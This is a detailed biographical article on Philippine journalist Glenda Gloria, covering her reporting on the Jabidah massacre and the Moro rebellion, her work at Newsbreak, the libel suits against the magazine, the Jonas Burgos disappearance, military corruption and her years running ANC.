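# Glenda Gloria: Career of a Philippine Journalist and Editor

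## Early reporting and the book on the Mindanao rebellion, 1985 to 2000

Glenda M. Gloria is a Philippine journalist and the executive editor of Rappler, a news site she co-founded in July 2011. She was its managing editor, in charge of the daily agenda, until she became executive editor on 16 November 2020. She co-founded the investigative magazine Newsbreak in 2001, and from 2008 to January 2011 she ran the ABS-CBN News Channel (ANC), a cable channel of the country's then-largest broadcaster. Rappler's *About Glenda M. Gloria* also lists earlier work for two Manila dailies, the nonprofit Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ) and international news agencies, and two books, one on the conflict in Mindanao and one on corruption in the military.

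### The press around the 1986 revolt

Gloria entered journalism just as the dictatorship of Ferdinand Marcos was ending. Marcos won the presidency in 1965, declared martial law in 1972 and gave his allies control of the press. *Marcos, martial law and memory* includes a first-hand recollection of five television channels and three newspapers, all owned by Marcos's cronies. An opposition press grew in the 1980s, particularly after the assassination of opposition leader Benigno "Ninoy" Aquino Jr. in 1983. One of its successes was a special edition of the magazine *Mr. & Ms.*, whose publisher, Eugenia "Eggie" Apostol, began to think about starting a daily. Other publishers advised against it, but she went ahead with her magazine staff and other journalists, with the idea that they would own the paper cooperatively.

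The result was the Philippine Daily Inquirer. The paper's *Like no other* dates the launch to 5 December 1985, while a former *Mr. & Ms.* journalist wrote in the Inquirer that the first issue reached the streets on 9 December. Marcos had called an early presidential election, and the new paper gave his challenger, Aquino's widow Corazon, the platform that the crony papers denied her. Circulation grew so fast that the Inquirer had to print at other companies' plants, some owned by Marcos's associates.

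After the election commission declared Marcos the winner, crowds filled EDSA, a Manila highway, to protect soldiers who had turned against him. On the evening of 25 February 1986 he left the palace in an American helicopter, on his way to Hawaii. Corazon Aquino became president and, as Vera Files recounts, threw out the Marcos constitution and had a new one written. Those four days were tense at the Inquirer. In PCIJ's *Edsa 20/20*, Apostol recalls a tip, one rumour among many, that Marcos's people would round up the staff and take them to an island. The editors chose "It's all over; FM flees" as their headline.

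The Philippine Daily Inquirer was a hard place to learn reporting. Another early reporter, in the paper's *Adversarial journalism in the early years*, describes it as short of money, with editors who growled at reporters over the telephone. One editor ordered, "Write the story. Leave malice to me." After the revolt, Apostol wanted the Inquirer to be less partisan, though still sympathetic to what the new government had to do. Competition also grew. Pamintuan (2026), in *The way we were*, remembers sceptics warning that The Philippine Star, which she joined some months after the revolt, would be the 23rd broadsheet. Forty years on, two women journalists who talked to the news site Bulatlat for *EDSA through their eyes* (2026) were less euphoric about what followed the revolt, and one of them asks why its gains did not reach ordinary people.

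### Training and first jobs

Gloria comes from Badoc, a town in Ilocos Norte, Marcos's home province. Her first byline appeared in The Ilocos Times, a community newspaper where she volunteered during college summers, according to Eclarin in *LHS alumna heads giant network's news channel*. In Manila she studied journalism at the University of Santo Tomas and was news editor of The Flame, the student publication of its Faculty of Arts and Letters. She graduated in 1985, according to The Flame, and took her first job, at the Inquirer, the same year.

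According to *Glenda M. Gloria*, a profile by the world association of news publishers, WAN-IFRA, she became a journalist "months before" the 1986 revolt. This is barely accurate, because the Inquirer had published for only about eleven weeks when Marcos fled. Nearly all of her professional career therefore came after the dictatorship.

She then worked for The Manila Times, PCIJ and foreign news agencies, covering politics, security and human rights. Her biographies list these jobs without dates, but she cannot have begun working for PCIJ before 1989, when a group of journalists founded it, according to ACFJ's *Throwback*.

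*Boss: Five Case Studies of Local Politics in the Philippines* (1995), a joint project of the PCIJ and the Institute for Popular Democracy, a research group, collected investigative journalists' studies of how politicians held power in five places. Gloria most likely wrote the chapter on Makati, Manila's business district, although the political scientist Ruth Lusterio, who reviewed the book, did not name the writers of the case studies. The chapter is about Jejomar Binay, a human rights lawyer who had marched against Marcos and then became mayor. It argues that Binay governed much as his predecessor Nemesio Yabut had. He attended funerals, ate breakfast with poor families and dealt with voters household by household, and he took over the machinery that Yabut had built from "masses, money, and municipio" (town hall). The writer called it the "greatest irony" that Makati had urbanised without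 modernising its politics.

Lusterio (1996), in *Local Politics in the Philippines*, was not persuaded by the method. She thought the Makati writer had decided from the start that Binay was a "boss" and then looked for evidence. None of the case studies explained how the reporters chose their key informants, who in Makati were the mayor's allies and enemies. She also pointed out that the supposed boss of Cavite, Juanito Remulla, lost the governorship to a political newcomer in May 1995, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of entrenched local power. These are fair objections to the book as social science, but they count for less against the Makati chapter as reporting. Binay's rise to vice-president in 2010 also lends the chapter some support.

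The chapter on Sulu, an island province in the far southwest of the country, is closer to Gloria's next work. Its writer found that local politicians depended on Manila for money and treated the province more as an arena for fighting rivals than as a place to govern. Sulu was also where the Moro rebellion began.

In 1999 Gloria finished a master's degree in political sociology at the London School of Economics on a Chevening scholarship, which the British government funds. By then she and a colleague had done much of the interviewing for a book on the Mindanao rebellion.

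### The Moro conflict

"Moro" is the collective name for the Muslim peoples of Mindanao, the large southern island, and of the smaller islands that run from it towards Borneo. In a working paper on their history, Tuminez counts thirteen such groups. The three dominant ones are the Maranaos around Lake Lanao, the Maguindanaos in central Mindanao and the Tausugs in Sulu. Islam may have arrived as early as the fourteenth century. The sultanates of Sulu and Maguindanao governed themselves and traded abroad for centuries, and the Sulu sultanate lasted into the early twentieth century. Tuminez puts the Moro population at roughly 4 to 5 million, about 5 percent of the country's population.

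Three armed groups matter for Gloria's reporting. The Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF), under Nur Misuari, began the modern war in the early 1970s and signed a peace agreement with the government in 1996. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) broke away from the MNLF and kept fighting. It made peace in 2014, and in March of that year 39 of its senior members were in Manila learning how to run a political party. Abu Sayyaf, the most radical of the three, became known for kidnappings and raids.

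When war broke out again in Sulu in February 2005, David (2005) wrote in *A Moro homeland* that the Marcos military had burned down Jolo, the provincial capital, thirty-one years earlier, and argued that people there still resented it. He thought total war against the rebels could not succeed.

### Under the Crescent Moon

Gloria wrote *Under the Crescent Moon: Rebellion in Mindanao* (2000) with Marites Dañguilan Vitug, with whom she founded Newsbreak a year later. Vitug had started at a business daily in the early 1980s and had already written a prize-winning book on the politics of logging. *Under the Crescent Moon* has 327 pages, including thirteen of references. A policy centre at the Ateneo university in Manila published it with the Institute for Popular Democracy, the group behind *Boss*. It was out by 1 June 2000, when the Inquirer printed a column about it by Michael Tan.

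The best-known chapter, "In the name of honor?", is about the Jabidah massacre, the killing of young Muslim military trainees in March 1968 on Corregidor, an island at the mouth of Manila Bay. Vitug and Gloria worked on it about thirty years after the killings. Marcos had denied everything, and a military court had convicted no one. The public had relied mainly on the account of one survivor, Jibin Arula, and the findings of Ninoy Aquino, then a young opposition senator, who had gone to Jolo to look for trainees.

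In 1997 and 1998 the two reporters persuaded officers and enlisted men to talk. Some had given or carried out orders in the operation, and others had known the recruits. They also found Lino Bocalan, a cigarette smuggler who had been a millionaire at 31. At his house in Cavite in 1998, he admitted that Marcos had asked him for help and that he had spent millions of pesos feeding and paying the men. The chapter reports that nothing remained of the training camp in the far south, but that the trainees' names and the date of their arrival were still on the walls on Corregidor.

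Vitug and Gloria (2018), summarizing the chapter for Rappler, write that the operation, Oplan Merdeka, aimed to take Sabah, a territory on Borneo that the Philippines claimed and that had joined the new Federation of Malaysia in 1963. About 17 men entered Sabah posing as forest rangers, mailmen and police to win over the many Filipinos living there and scout landing places. A commando unit called Jabidah was then supposed to cause enough havoc for Manila to step in and take control, or for the residents to secede.

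From August to December 1967, Major Eduardo Martelino trained close to 200 Tausug and Sama men on Simunul, an island in Tawi-Tawi. He offered them guns and a place in an elite force. On 30 December a navy ship took between 135 and 180 of them north (Aquino and a former army captain gave different counts), and they landed on Corregidor on 3 January 1968.

The plan failed there because the army did not pay the recruits the 50 pesos a month it had promised. They ate badly and slept on cots in a bombed-out hospital while their officers stayed in an air-conditioned hotel across the bay. About 62 of them signed a secret petition to Marcos. Martelino met the four leaders, three of whom have not been accounted for since. The army then disarmed the other 58 signatories and treated them as resigned from 1 March.

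Some trainees moved to another camp, and 24 sailed home on 16 March. Two days later, at two in the morning, twelve men left the barracks for what they thought was a flight home. They never reappeared. At four, a second group of twelve, including Arula, rode to the airstrip under armed escort. He told the authors that a lieutenant ordered them off the truck and into a line, and that he heard shots and saw the others fall "like dominoes". He ran with a bullet in his thigh, and two fishermen picked him up on a neighbouring island by eight o'clock.

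The soldiers' testimony adds most to the account of the clean-up that followed. A presidential helicopter brought Special Forces men to the island, where they found burned bodies tied to trees near the airstrip. On the orders of the army chief, General Romeo Espino, they spent the afternoon gathering flesh, bones and bullet shells. At dawn the next day they flew the remains over Manila Bay in ponchos weighted with stones and dropped them into the sea. Marcos's side had called Arula a Malaysian plant, but that claim was much harder to maintain once the military's own men described disposing of the bodies.

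The evidence still has gaps. The soldiers lost count of the dead. Rappler's figure of "at least 23" matches the two groups of twelve minus Arula, so about half of those counted are men who vanished and whom no witness in the summary saw die. The sources were also recalling events three decades old, and the authors judged that those involved had "not fully come clean". One background detail cannot be right, because according to the summary, Philippine intelligence worried in the early 1960s about a pan-Islamic movement with money from Muammar Gaddafi, who took power in Libya only in 1969. None of this affects the core of the account. Eight officers and 16 enlisted men faced a court martial in 1968, and the court cleared them all in 1971.

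In *Remembering the Jabidah Massacre*, an extract published by Positively Filipino, Vitug and Gloria call the killings "the spark that lit the Muslim rebellion" and compare them to the 1971 grenade attack on an opposition rally at Manila's Plaza Miranda. Many Moros hold the same view. The MNLF's website carries text matching the chapter, and CANVAS's reading list on the killings, *Oplan Merdeka and the Jabidah Massacre*, includes the account alongside reports of the Muslim region's government commemorating the massacre as the trigger of its revolution. The former rebels' adoption of the account shows how well it fits their own sense of what happened, but does not independently confirm it. The main criticism of the book concerned its treatment of the rebellion's underlying causes.

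### Reception and the award

The fullest review appeared in The Philippine Star on 20 February 2005, during the same fighting in Sulu. The web version has no byline, but the reviewer was very probably the novelist F. Sionil José, a columnist for the Star, since the piece draws on travels in Mindanao in the 1950s for the old Manila Times, where José then worked. In Jose (2014), *F. Sionil Jose to MILF leaders*, he returns to the theme, telling the MILF's trainee politicians that "we must understand why men rebel". Parts of the review seem to be older than its date, because it discusses whether the United States will make war on the Taliban, a war that had begun by October 2001.

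The Philippine Star's *How do you solve a problem like the Moro?* (2005) also describes the rest of the book. Vitug and Gloria traced the rebellion's outside support to Libya, Malaysia and Afghanistan, among others. They followed its growth at home through schools, clan ties and the manoeuvres of Moro politicians, and reconstructed secret negotiations and the 1995 raid on the town of Ipil. Chapter titles such as "When warriors talk peace", "Into the mainstream" and "The MILF story" suggest that *Under the Crescent Moon* gives considerable attention to the peace with the MNLF and to the MILF, which stayed outside it.

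The reviewer found the book damning about Misuari, the MNLF leader, who had complained that the government gave him too little support. Vitug and Gloria documented billions that the government had released to him, which the reviewer says he "did not account for" and spent lavishly on himself and on entertainment. The review repeats this charge without figures or any response from Misuari. It does show that Vitug and Gloria, who had exposed the army's worst secret about the Moros, did not write as partisans of the Moro cause, since they also examined the finances of the Moros' best-known leader.

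The reviewer complained that the book shows "very little of Mindanao before the conflict erupted", and he filled the gap from memory. In the mid-1950s he had stayed in Buluan, a Moro town at the edge of a forest, while settlers were clearing the jungle nearby to build the towns of Tacurong and Marbel. Ten years later the settler towns were booming and Buluan was still sleepy. He attributed the difference to the drive of migrants who had left their old supports behind, not to religion. He had also spent six weeks in Jolo while battalions, aircraft and navy ships failed to catch Hadji Kamlon, an ageing Tausug chieftain with about a hundred men.

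The complaint is partly fair, because a history that opens with Jabidah makes the rebellion look like a response to one crime by one government and leaves Christian settlement of the south and the quarrel over land in the background. But the reviewer was not always careful. He dated the massacre to 1967 and wrote that the army killed the recruits to keep the project secret, whereas the book describes a mutiny over pay. As remedies, he proposed economic development, a federal constitution and moving the national capital to Mindanao.

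An annotated bibliography of Mindanao includes the book and describes it as "exhaustively researched, evenhanded, and briskly written". The library catalogue of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional body, has the same phrase, so both compilers probably copied it from the publisher's blurb.

*Under the Crescent Moon* won a National Book Award, given annually by the Manila Critics Circle, a group of critics and columnists, in 2001. Dimaculangan (2008), in *Journalists Marites Danguilan Vitug and Glenda Gloria hold key positions in ABS-CBN*, gives that year, as do Eclarin and a biography of Vitug from SOPA, the Society of Publishers in Asia. Alba's list of winners includes the book as one of three in the journalism category for 2000, because the Circle labelled its awards by the year of the books and presented them the year after. De La Salle University's *2000 national book awards* (2001) records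 the ceremony for the 2000 awards on 8 September 2001. The Flame's 2025 profile dates the prize to 2011. That date probably comes from Gloria's second book, *The Enemy Within*, which appeared in 2011 and which the profile credits with the same award. Rappler's biography lists the award only for the Mindanao book.

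## Newsbreak and reporting on the military, 2001 to 2011

Vitug and Gloria were already running the magazine Newsbreak when *Under the Crescent Moon* won its award in September 2001. The magazine's first issue came out on 24 January 2001, four days after Gloria Macapagal Arroyo replaced Joseph Estrada as president. A second round of mass protests on EDSA had forced Estrada out. Arroyo held office until 2010, and the main libel complaints against Newsbreak in those years came from her husband and one of her political allies.

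### The magazine and its money

Vitug, the editor-in-chief, wrote the notes to readers and spoke for the magazine when it was sued. Gloria, the managing editor, supervised and coordinated the reporting and continued to write long articles, many of them about the armed forces. Gemma Bagayaua, later Bagayaua-Mendoza, joined in the first month as a researcher and writer and became online editor in 2006, according to Rappler's *About Gemma B. Mendoza*.

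Newsbreak aimed at a narrow audience, which a former contributor described in *A sad day for Philippine journalism* (2007) as politicians, businessmen, investors and intellectuals. The contributor, who admitted to being biased, recalled that badly paid reporters in Manila took envelopes of cash from the people they covered, and admired Newsbreak's editors for denouncing the practice. Raymond Bonner profiled the magazine for The New York Times in July 2005 under the headline "Editors Tackle Taboos With Girlish Glee", and SOPA quotes the Times as crediting it with "spunk and spice" and with independence from the powerful.

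Newsbreak's independence depended on money from Antonio "Tonyboy" Cojuangco, the wealthy owner of the television network ABC 5. Public Trust Media Group published the magazine, but Cojuangco provided the seed capital and bought advertisements in it. PCIJ's *Public affairs shows sacrificed to cut ABC 5's financial losses* (2007) describes the magazine as "cash-strapped" despite his support. By early 2007 its staff had been working without pay for some time.

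In the issue of 29 January 2007, the magazine's 179th, Vitug told readers that only one more printed edition would follow. She blamed a market dominated by glossy magazines. The magazine had begun as a weekly and was a monthly by the end, averaging about one issue every twelve days over six years.

Politics may also have played a part. IFEX's *Philippines* (2007), an alert from an international network of free-expression groups, includes a text message in which Vitug said Cojuangco "might have been forced to stop financing the magazine". The justice secretary had accused Cojuangco of involvement in a coup attempt in February 2006, and ABC 5 had just cancelled two programmes critical of Arroyo. ABS-CBN, a rival network, linked these events and implied that Cojuangco was appeasing the government.

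PCIJ thought this reckless. ABC 5 had cancelled all its public affairs programmes, not only the critical ones, and had spent more than 100 million pesos on a talent show that flopped. Some of its staff had gone months without wages. PCIJ's sources did not all agree, and one insider called the official explanation of poor ratings a "lame, false excuse". Their evidence was about the television station, but an owner who could not pay his employees hardly needed pressure from the palace to drop a magazine that was losing money. Looking back in 2022, on Rappler's tenth anniversary, Vitug gave a more general reason why small independent publications fail, which is that advertisers fear the backlash against critical reporting.

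Newsbreak planned to fund the website through advertising and paid subscriptions while its editors looked for money to revive the print edition. Abe Olandres, a technology blogger whom Newsbreak had asked to train its staff in blogging and podcasting, described the plan in *Newsbreak Magazine to go 100% online* and called the move online "a huge challenge". Newsbreak still printed several issues later in 2007, each covering a few months, and occasional editions after that. It partnered with ABS-CBN in 2008 and later became part of Rappler.

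### The wreath

In mid-2005 Gloria was covering the worst crisis of Arroyo's presidency. Recordings had surfaced that seemed to capture the president discussing the 2004 vote with an election official, and her opponents accused her of rigging it. In Newsbreak's 4 July issue, Gloria wrote that the armed forces' intelligence service was the "number one suspect" in the wiretapping. In her next article on the military for the magazine, she reported that certain officers had allegedly taken part in election fraud in the Muslim region of Mindanao.

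On the evening of 2 August a man brought a funeral wreath to Gloria's family home in Quezon City, with orders to hand it to her personally. The ribbon read, "Condolences from your loving friends." When Gloria questioned him, he said that a man of about 30, in a black car, had bought the wreath from the small flower shop where he worked.

Newsbreak published an account of the delivery online the next day. Its editors wrote that threats came with the job but that they took this one seriously. They hoped publicity would give Gloria "the best protection". IFEX circulated their statement abroad.

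They had reason to take it seriously. *Attacks on the Press 2005*, the annual survey by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), describes the murder that year of Agustin, a newspaperman who was about to release a special edition on corruption and illegal logging in a nearby town. The gunman accused the town's mayor of planning the killing, which the mayor denied. Some reporters in Manila formed a group to train colleagues in firearms. Convictions for killing journalists were extremely rare, so a threatened editor could expect little from the police, and going public at least made harming her riskier. The delivery man's description did not identify the buyer, however. Only the timing connects the wreath with the articles on the military, and the timing is weak evidence of who sent it because those articles could have angered rival groups of officers.

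### The president's husband sues

On 14 December 2006 Gloria and four colleagues posted bail in Manila on a charge of criminal libel, after a complaint by Jose Miguel "Mike" Arroyo, the president's husband. The other accused were Vitug, the editorial consultant Jose Dalisay, the former business editor Ricky Carandang and a former contributing editor, Booma Cruz. Each paid 10,000 pesos, about 200 dollars, before a judge could issue a warrant for their arrest.

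The article, "More Properties?", was about houses in San Francisco that Arroyo had allegedly failed to declare. It followed the 10 November 2003 cover story, "San Francisco: The Arroyos' Favorite City". The Center for Media Freedom and Responsibility (CMFR), a Philippine press monitor, dates the article to 3 December 2003 in *Newsbreak staff posts bail for Arroyo libel charge*. GMA News' *Journalists charged with libel by Mike Arroyo* gives 8 December 2005, probably by mistake, since another GMA News story agrees with CMFR. The list also includes a sixth accused, the editorial consultant R. E. Otico, who was not among the five who posted bail that day.

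An assistant city prosecutor had found that the journalists meant to convey "false and malicious insinuations" about Arroyo. Vitug argued that Newsbreak had been open about the article's limits, telling readers that it was following leads, and that it had pursued those leads and stated what it found. This is a reasonable defence of the reporters' good faith, though it is also an admission that some of the material was unproven when they printed it. Vitug was more worried about the message to other journalists than about losing in court.

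She had grounds for that. By then Arroyo had brought ten libel suits against 43 journalists, and the total later reached 46. In October 2006 a judge ordered the arrest of nine people from the daily Malaya, who could face six months to six years in prison if convicted (CPJ, 2006). In November police went to the presidential palace's press area looking for Mia Gonzalez, who had written for Newsbreak under another name, but did not find her. Arroyo's lawyer denied that his client had anything to do with the attempt, according to PCIJ's *A death threat and an arrest attempt* (2006). For journalists facing suits on this scale, a fine of a few thousand pesos mattered less than the time, the lawyers and the risk of a police visit at work.

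In May 2007, after heart surgery, Arroyo announced that he was dropping his libel suits against journalists, so the case against Gloria seems to have ended without a verdict on whether the article was true.

A second case has caused some confusion about Gloria's record. Luis "Chavit" Singson, governor of Ilocos Sur and an ally of President Arroyo, also sued Newsbreak for libel, and police arrested Bagayaua at the office on 7 March 2007. CPJ's *In the Philippines, Newsbreak editors arrested on libel charges* traces the complaint to "Where Factions Thrive", a 12 February article in which Gloria named Singson among five people who had helped Arroyo survive the election scandal. CPJ's *Attacks on the Press 2007* lists Gloria among the accused.

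This is probably wrong. CMFR's *Five journalists post bail; editor released after a night in jail* lists Vitug, Bagayaua, Lala Rimando, Aries Rufo and the former managing director, Maan Hontiveros, but not Gloria. PCIJ's *Vigan RTC sets arraignment of Newsbreak staff for libel* (2011) lists the same five people and traces the suit to an earlier print story about Singson's business interests. Singson offered to withdraw the case in return for an apology. In August 2011, more than four years after the arrest, a court in his province ordered the arraignment.

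### Jonas Burgos

Gloria's best-known article for Newsbreak, "Trapped in a Web of Lives", is about a man who vanished from a shopping mall. Rappler confirmed that the title uses "Lives", not "Lies", when it reprinted the article in 2013. PCIJ (2008) places it in the issue for December 2007 to February 2008. Gloria later dated it to October 2007, which cannot be right because the article mentions going to press in mid-November.

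Jonas Burgos was the son of Joe Burgos, a newspaper publisher who had defied Marcos. On 28 April 2007, several people seized him in a restaurant at the Ever Gotesco mall in Quezon City and dragged him out while he shouted that he was an activist. The police and the military blamed the New People's Army, the communist guerrilla force. His mother, Edita, suspected the military and asked the Court of Appeals to order it to produce him.

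Gloria interviewed Edita Burgos, people close to Jonas, former rebels and army officers, and followed the court hearings. The strongest physical evidence was the licence plate number of the Toyota Revo that took Jonas away, TAB 194, which a mall guard had written down. The plate belonged to an Isuzu that soldiers of the 56th Infantry Battalion had impounded in June 2006 on suspicion of illegal logging. They kept the vehicle at their headquarters in Bulacan, the province north of Manila where Jonas was active. The army replied that the plate had gone missing while the battalion was away training. Police investigators suggested that the Isuzu's owner had stolen it out of a grudge and given it to the guerrillas. Under questioning by the appeals justices, one investigator admitted that this was only "my personal view".

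The official case against the NPA had other problems. In August 2007 the police presented three supposed guerrillas who said that the NPA had ordered Burgos's arrest for stealing its funds. One of them, Emerito Lipio, had supposedly been arrested that month, but newspapers had reported his capture by police and soldiers in July 2006. Gloria also argued that the NPA had no obvious reason to drag a condemned member through a crowded mall, since its practice after the purges of the 1980s had been to shoot such members and leave them where they fell. This argument is weaker than the license plate evidence, because a guerrilla army can change its methods.

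In the article, Gloria reported that Burgos had joined the communist movement around 1998 and probably worked in its intelligence network, and she accused the NPA of lying when it denied knowing him. These were serious claims to print about a missing man whose captors might have been looking for a justification, and some of them rested on unnamed sources and an army dossier. Gloria argued, "That he's a rebel doesn't make his abduction right." His rebel ties also gave her a motive for the abduction. The army was investigating a young officer of the same battalion, Second Lieutenant Dick Abletes, for passing secrets to the NPA, and a source close to Burgos told her that the two men had dealt with each other.

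Every officer she approached denied responsibility or avoided the question. Lieutenant Colonel Noel Clement, who had commanded the battalion until January 2007, told her, "My conscience is clear." The army's counterintelligence chief, Colonel Ed Año, confirmed the arrest of Abletes, called any link with Burgos "uncertain" and refused to say more because the matter was classified. General Hermogenes Esperon, the chief of staff, released an internal inquiry, but his investigators had asked how the battalion lost the plate, not what had happened to Burgos.

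Another Newsbreak story from the same weeks, which Rappler also reprinted, helps to explain why soldiers might seize an unarmed man in a city. In Central Luzon, the region that includes Bulacan, 5,000 army troops were operating against about 200 armed guerrillas. Officers had come to think that the real war was against the legal organisations that supported the rebels. In a 2007 assessment that Newsbreak obtained, the armed forces admitted that of the people they had "neutralized", which to soldiers could mean arrested, wounded or killed, only about a fifth were on their own target list.

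In April 2012 Gloria returned to the case with evidence that clarified the sequence of events. It came from the Commission on Human Rights, which had investigated on the Supreme Court's orders. By this account, the army arrested Abletes on 26 March 2007 and had him keep texting his rebel contacts from custody, telling them he was away on a course. Burgos agreed to meet him in April without knowing about the arrest. The go-between, Melissa Reyes, was by then working for the military. In 2007 Gloria's sources had disagreed about whether the arrest came before or after the abduction, and the meeting could have been a trap only if the arrest came first. Her 2012 account also says the abductors used the Isuzu itself, which looks like a mistake. The Inquirer's opinion piece *Jonas Burgos, 'desaparecido'* identifies the vehicle as the Revo, as the guard did.

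The commission's investigators also identified a suspect, Major Harry Baliaga Jr. An anonymous informant had told them that an officer due for promotion led the abduction. They checked the army roster, narrowed the search to the 56th battalion and found a military academy class page on Facebook. A busboy who had seen the abduction picked out Baliaga from the class yearbook and other photographs.

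In March 2013 the Court of Appeals held the police and the military "accountable and responsible" for the disappearance. Edita Burgos then gave the Supreme Court what she said was a photograph of her son in captivity, along with other documents. Baliaga was the only person to stand trial, and a Quezon City judge acquitted him of arbitrary detention in 2017, as the Inquirer reported in *Jonas Burgos case*. Gloria's main conclusion, that the trail led to the military and not to the NPA, has therefore held up well. The commission's evidence supports her explanation of the motive, but no conviction has confirmed it, and Burgos was still missing ten years after the abduction.

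### The Ongpin and McLuhan prizes

On 26 June 2008 the article won one of two grand prizes at the Jaime V. Ongpin Awards for Excellence in Journalism, which reward investigative and explanatory reporting. CMFR runs the awards in memory of a former finance secretary who championed press freedom. The judges called Gloria's work "a comprehensive, well-researched and compelling story", and she received 70,000 pesos. The other grand prize also went to a Newsbreak article, Roel Landingin's report on the dispute over a new terminal at Manila's airport. Two more Newsbreak stories were finalists, although the magazine had stopped printing regularly the year before.

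At the same ceremony Gloria received the Marshall McLuhan Prize from the Canadian embassy, which started the programme in 1997 to encourage responsible journalism. According to Filipino Journal's *Joseph Morong is 2015 Marshall McLuhan Awardee*, the winner gets a study tour of Canada and meets journalists, officials and civic groups. Both prizes recognised the same article on the same day, so they are probably closer to one judgement of its quality than to two.

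### The Enemy Within

Gloria's book on military corruption, *The Enemy Within*, grew out of a 2004 scandal over the unexplained wealth of Major General Carlos Garcia, the comptroller of the armed forces. She wrote it with Rufo and Bagayaua-Mendoza, and Newsbreak launched it on 5 October 2011. PCIJ (2011) had already published a "corruption map" of the military that February, based on ten years of its own investigations, audit reports and new interviews with soldiers. Gloria said at the launch that she and her co-authors wanted to "connect the dots between military corruption and civilian neglect or complicity".

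The central scheme was "conversion", the use of budgeted money for something other than its official purpose. A field commander might falsify paperwork to get cash for supplies that his budget did not cover. Once false papers were routine, an officer could use the same method to enrich himself, and an auditor would find it hard to tell the two uses apart. In *The Enemy Within*, Gloria, Rufo and Bagayaua-Mendoza (2011) quote a budget official who accepted part of the blame: "We taught them to lie to us and to fool us." The military also overstated its troop numbers, which brought in extra money that officers could misuse. Chiefs of staff changed so often that few had time to reform anything.

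Rufo's chapter on peacekeeping describes a simpler opportunity for theft. The United Nations reimburses countries that send it troops, and the Philippine share should have passed through the country's mission in New York. The military asked for the money to go straight to a bank account in Makati, and the government agreed, without civilian oversight. The auditor Heidi Mendoza later testified that 50 million pesos of such money was missing.

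The chapter on Garcia's plea bargain involves the largest sums. Prosecutors had accused him of amassing 303 million pesos. In 2010 they agreed to drop the plunder charge if he pleaded guilty to lesser offences and handed over property and deposits worth 135 million. He was home by Christmas, after five years in jail. Rufo found that the state was giving up even more than it seemed. It was already seeking the assets in two forfeiture cases before another division of the Sandiganbayan, the anti-corruption court, and nobody had told that division about the deal.

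Rufo did not attribute all of this to collusion. The prosecution had relied on a written statement by Garcia's wife and on Mendoza's testimony, which other witnesses contradicted and cross-examination badly weakened. It had not persuaded any military supplier to testify, and one prosecutor admitted that the defence had reached the suppliers first. This evidence suggests that the plunder case was already very weak before the plea bargain, although Rufo blamed the Ombudsman, the official in charge of such prosecutions, for giving it so little support.

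Most of the officials who responded publicly to the book were now responsible for reform. At the launch, which Rappler covered, the chief of staff, General Eduardo Oban, promised an inventory of troops and equipment. The budget secretary, Florencio Abad, promised to pay salaries directly into soldiers' bank accounts and to test purchase cards in place of cash advances. These measures were meant to curb padded rosters and loosely controlled cash. Joseph Emilio Abaya, a congressman and former naval officer, wanted cadets to read the book because young lieutenants took charge of men and money without knowing the auditing rules.

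The security analyst Rommel Banlaoi praised the book highly but said that newspapers, talk shows and official inquiries had already told much of the story. In *Book Review* (2011), he attributed the corruption to "a few bad men in uniform" working with civilian officials. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the book's argument that the budget system pushed even honest commanders into fraud.

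Garcia went back to prison in September 2011, a few weeks before the launch, after President Benigno Aquino III approved a court martial's 2005 verdict against him for misdeclaring his assets and hiding his permanent residence in the United States. The Sandiganbayan nevertheless upheld the plea bargain in April 2013.

*The Enemy Within* almost certainly did not win a National Book Award in 2011, although The Flame credits it with one. On the Manila Critics Circle's usual schedule, a book launched in October 2011 would not have been eligible until 2012. The author's note to Gloria (2022), in *Holding the line*, mentions the award only for the Mindanao book.

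## From ANC to Rappler, 2008 to 2020

In April 2008 the broadcaster ABS-CBN hired Gloria and Vitug, the two editors who ran the magazine Newsbreak. Gloria became chief operating officer of ANC, its cable news channel, and Vitug became editor-in-chief of its news website, abs-cbnnews.com. Both worked under Maria Ressa, a former CNN correspondent who had led the network's news operation since 2004 and later founded Rappler with Gloria. Vitug still headed Newsbreak, which supplied content to the website under a partnership, and Gloria was still the magazine's managing editor in September 2008.

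### Running a news channel

Dimaculangan reported that Gloria wanted ANC to break news quickly and also explain it. "There is no room for empty talk," she said. She also wanted "better and stronger editorial control", because the political climate was tense and the channel had to be accurate and fair. This was a print editor's concern, since on live television a reporter can broadcast a claim before an editor has checked it. She added that ANC's viewers in major cities abroad needed more than headlines.

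Along with the appointments, Ressa announced a partnership with Al Jazeera English, which she called a first for Philippine television. ANC began showing the network's half-hour newscast live from Kuala Lumpur at four o'clock on weekdays. Its anchor, Veronica Pedrosa, and its Manila correspondent, Marga Ortigas, had both worked for ABS-CBN. Ortigas often reported from Mindanao and had interviewed members of Abu Sayyaf the year before. The deal was in place when Gloria arrived, so Ressa probably deserves the credit for it.

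As head of the news channel ANC, Gloria still criticized how the press covered Mindanao. On 5 August 2008, the government and the MILF were supposed to meet in Kuala Lumpur to sign a memorandum on Moro ancestral land, but the signing fell through. The following month, she told a seminar for journalists that the media had abdicated their watchdog role in covering the negotiations (PCIJ, *Journalism and conflict in the Philippines*, 2008).

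According to Rappler's early biography of Gloria, ANC's revenues grew by 400 percent under her, and she played a key role in bringing social media into the network's coverage of the 2010 election. Taken literally, that is a fivefold rise in revenues in less than three years. The biography gives no peso amounts, and the period included a presidential election, which usually brings broadcasters extra advertising, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth was her doing.

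CMFR's *Improving coverage by the public/current affairs programs* found that television covered the 2010 election much better than the earlier campaigns CMFR had monitored. Programmes explained campaign finance, the complicated party-list system and the country's first automated count, and relied less on exchanges of quotes between rival candidates. The programmes CMFR discussed included two ANC shows, *Strictly Politics* and *Talkback with Tina Palma*, but also shows on the rival network GMA, so the improvement was not limited to ANC.

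Gloria left in January 2011. Her official biographies give no reason, but Ressa's departure probably had a lot to do with it. On 11 October 2010 Ressa announced that she would not renew her contract, which expired on 3 January. CMFR's *Ressa Resigns as ABS CBN News VP* names her replacement as Regina Reyes, the head of the North America bureau. GMA News' *ABS-CBN's Ressa quits at critical time for networks* noted that the announcement came at a bad time for the industry, because viewers and politicians had been criticising both big networks. By then Ressa and Gloria were talking about starting something of their own.

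### How Rappler began

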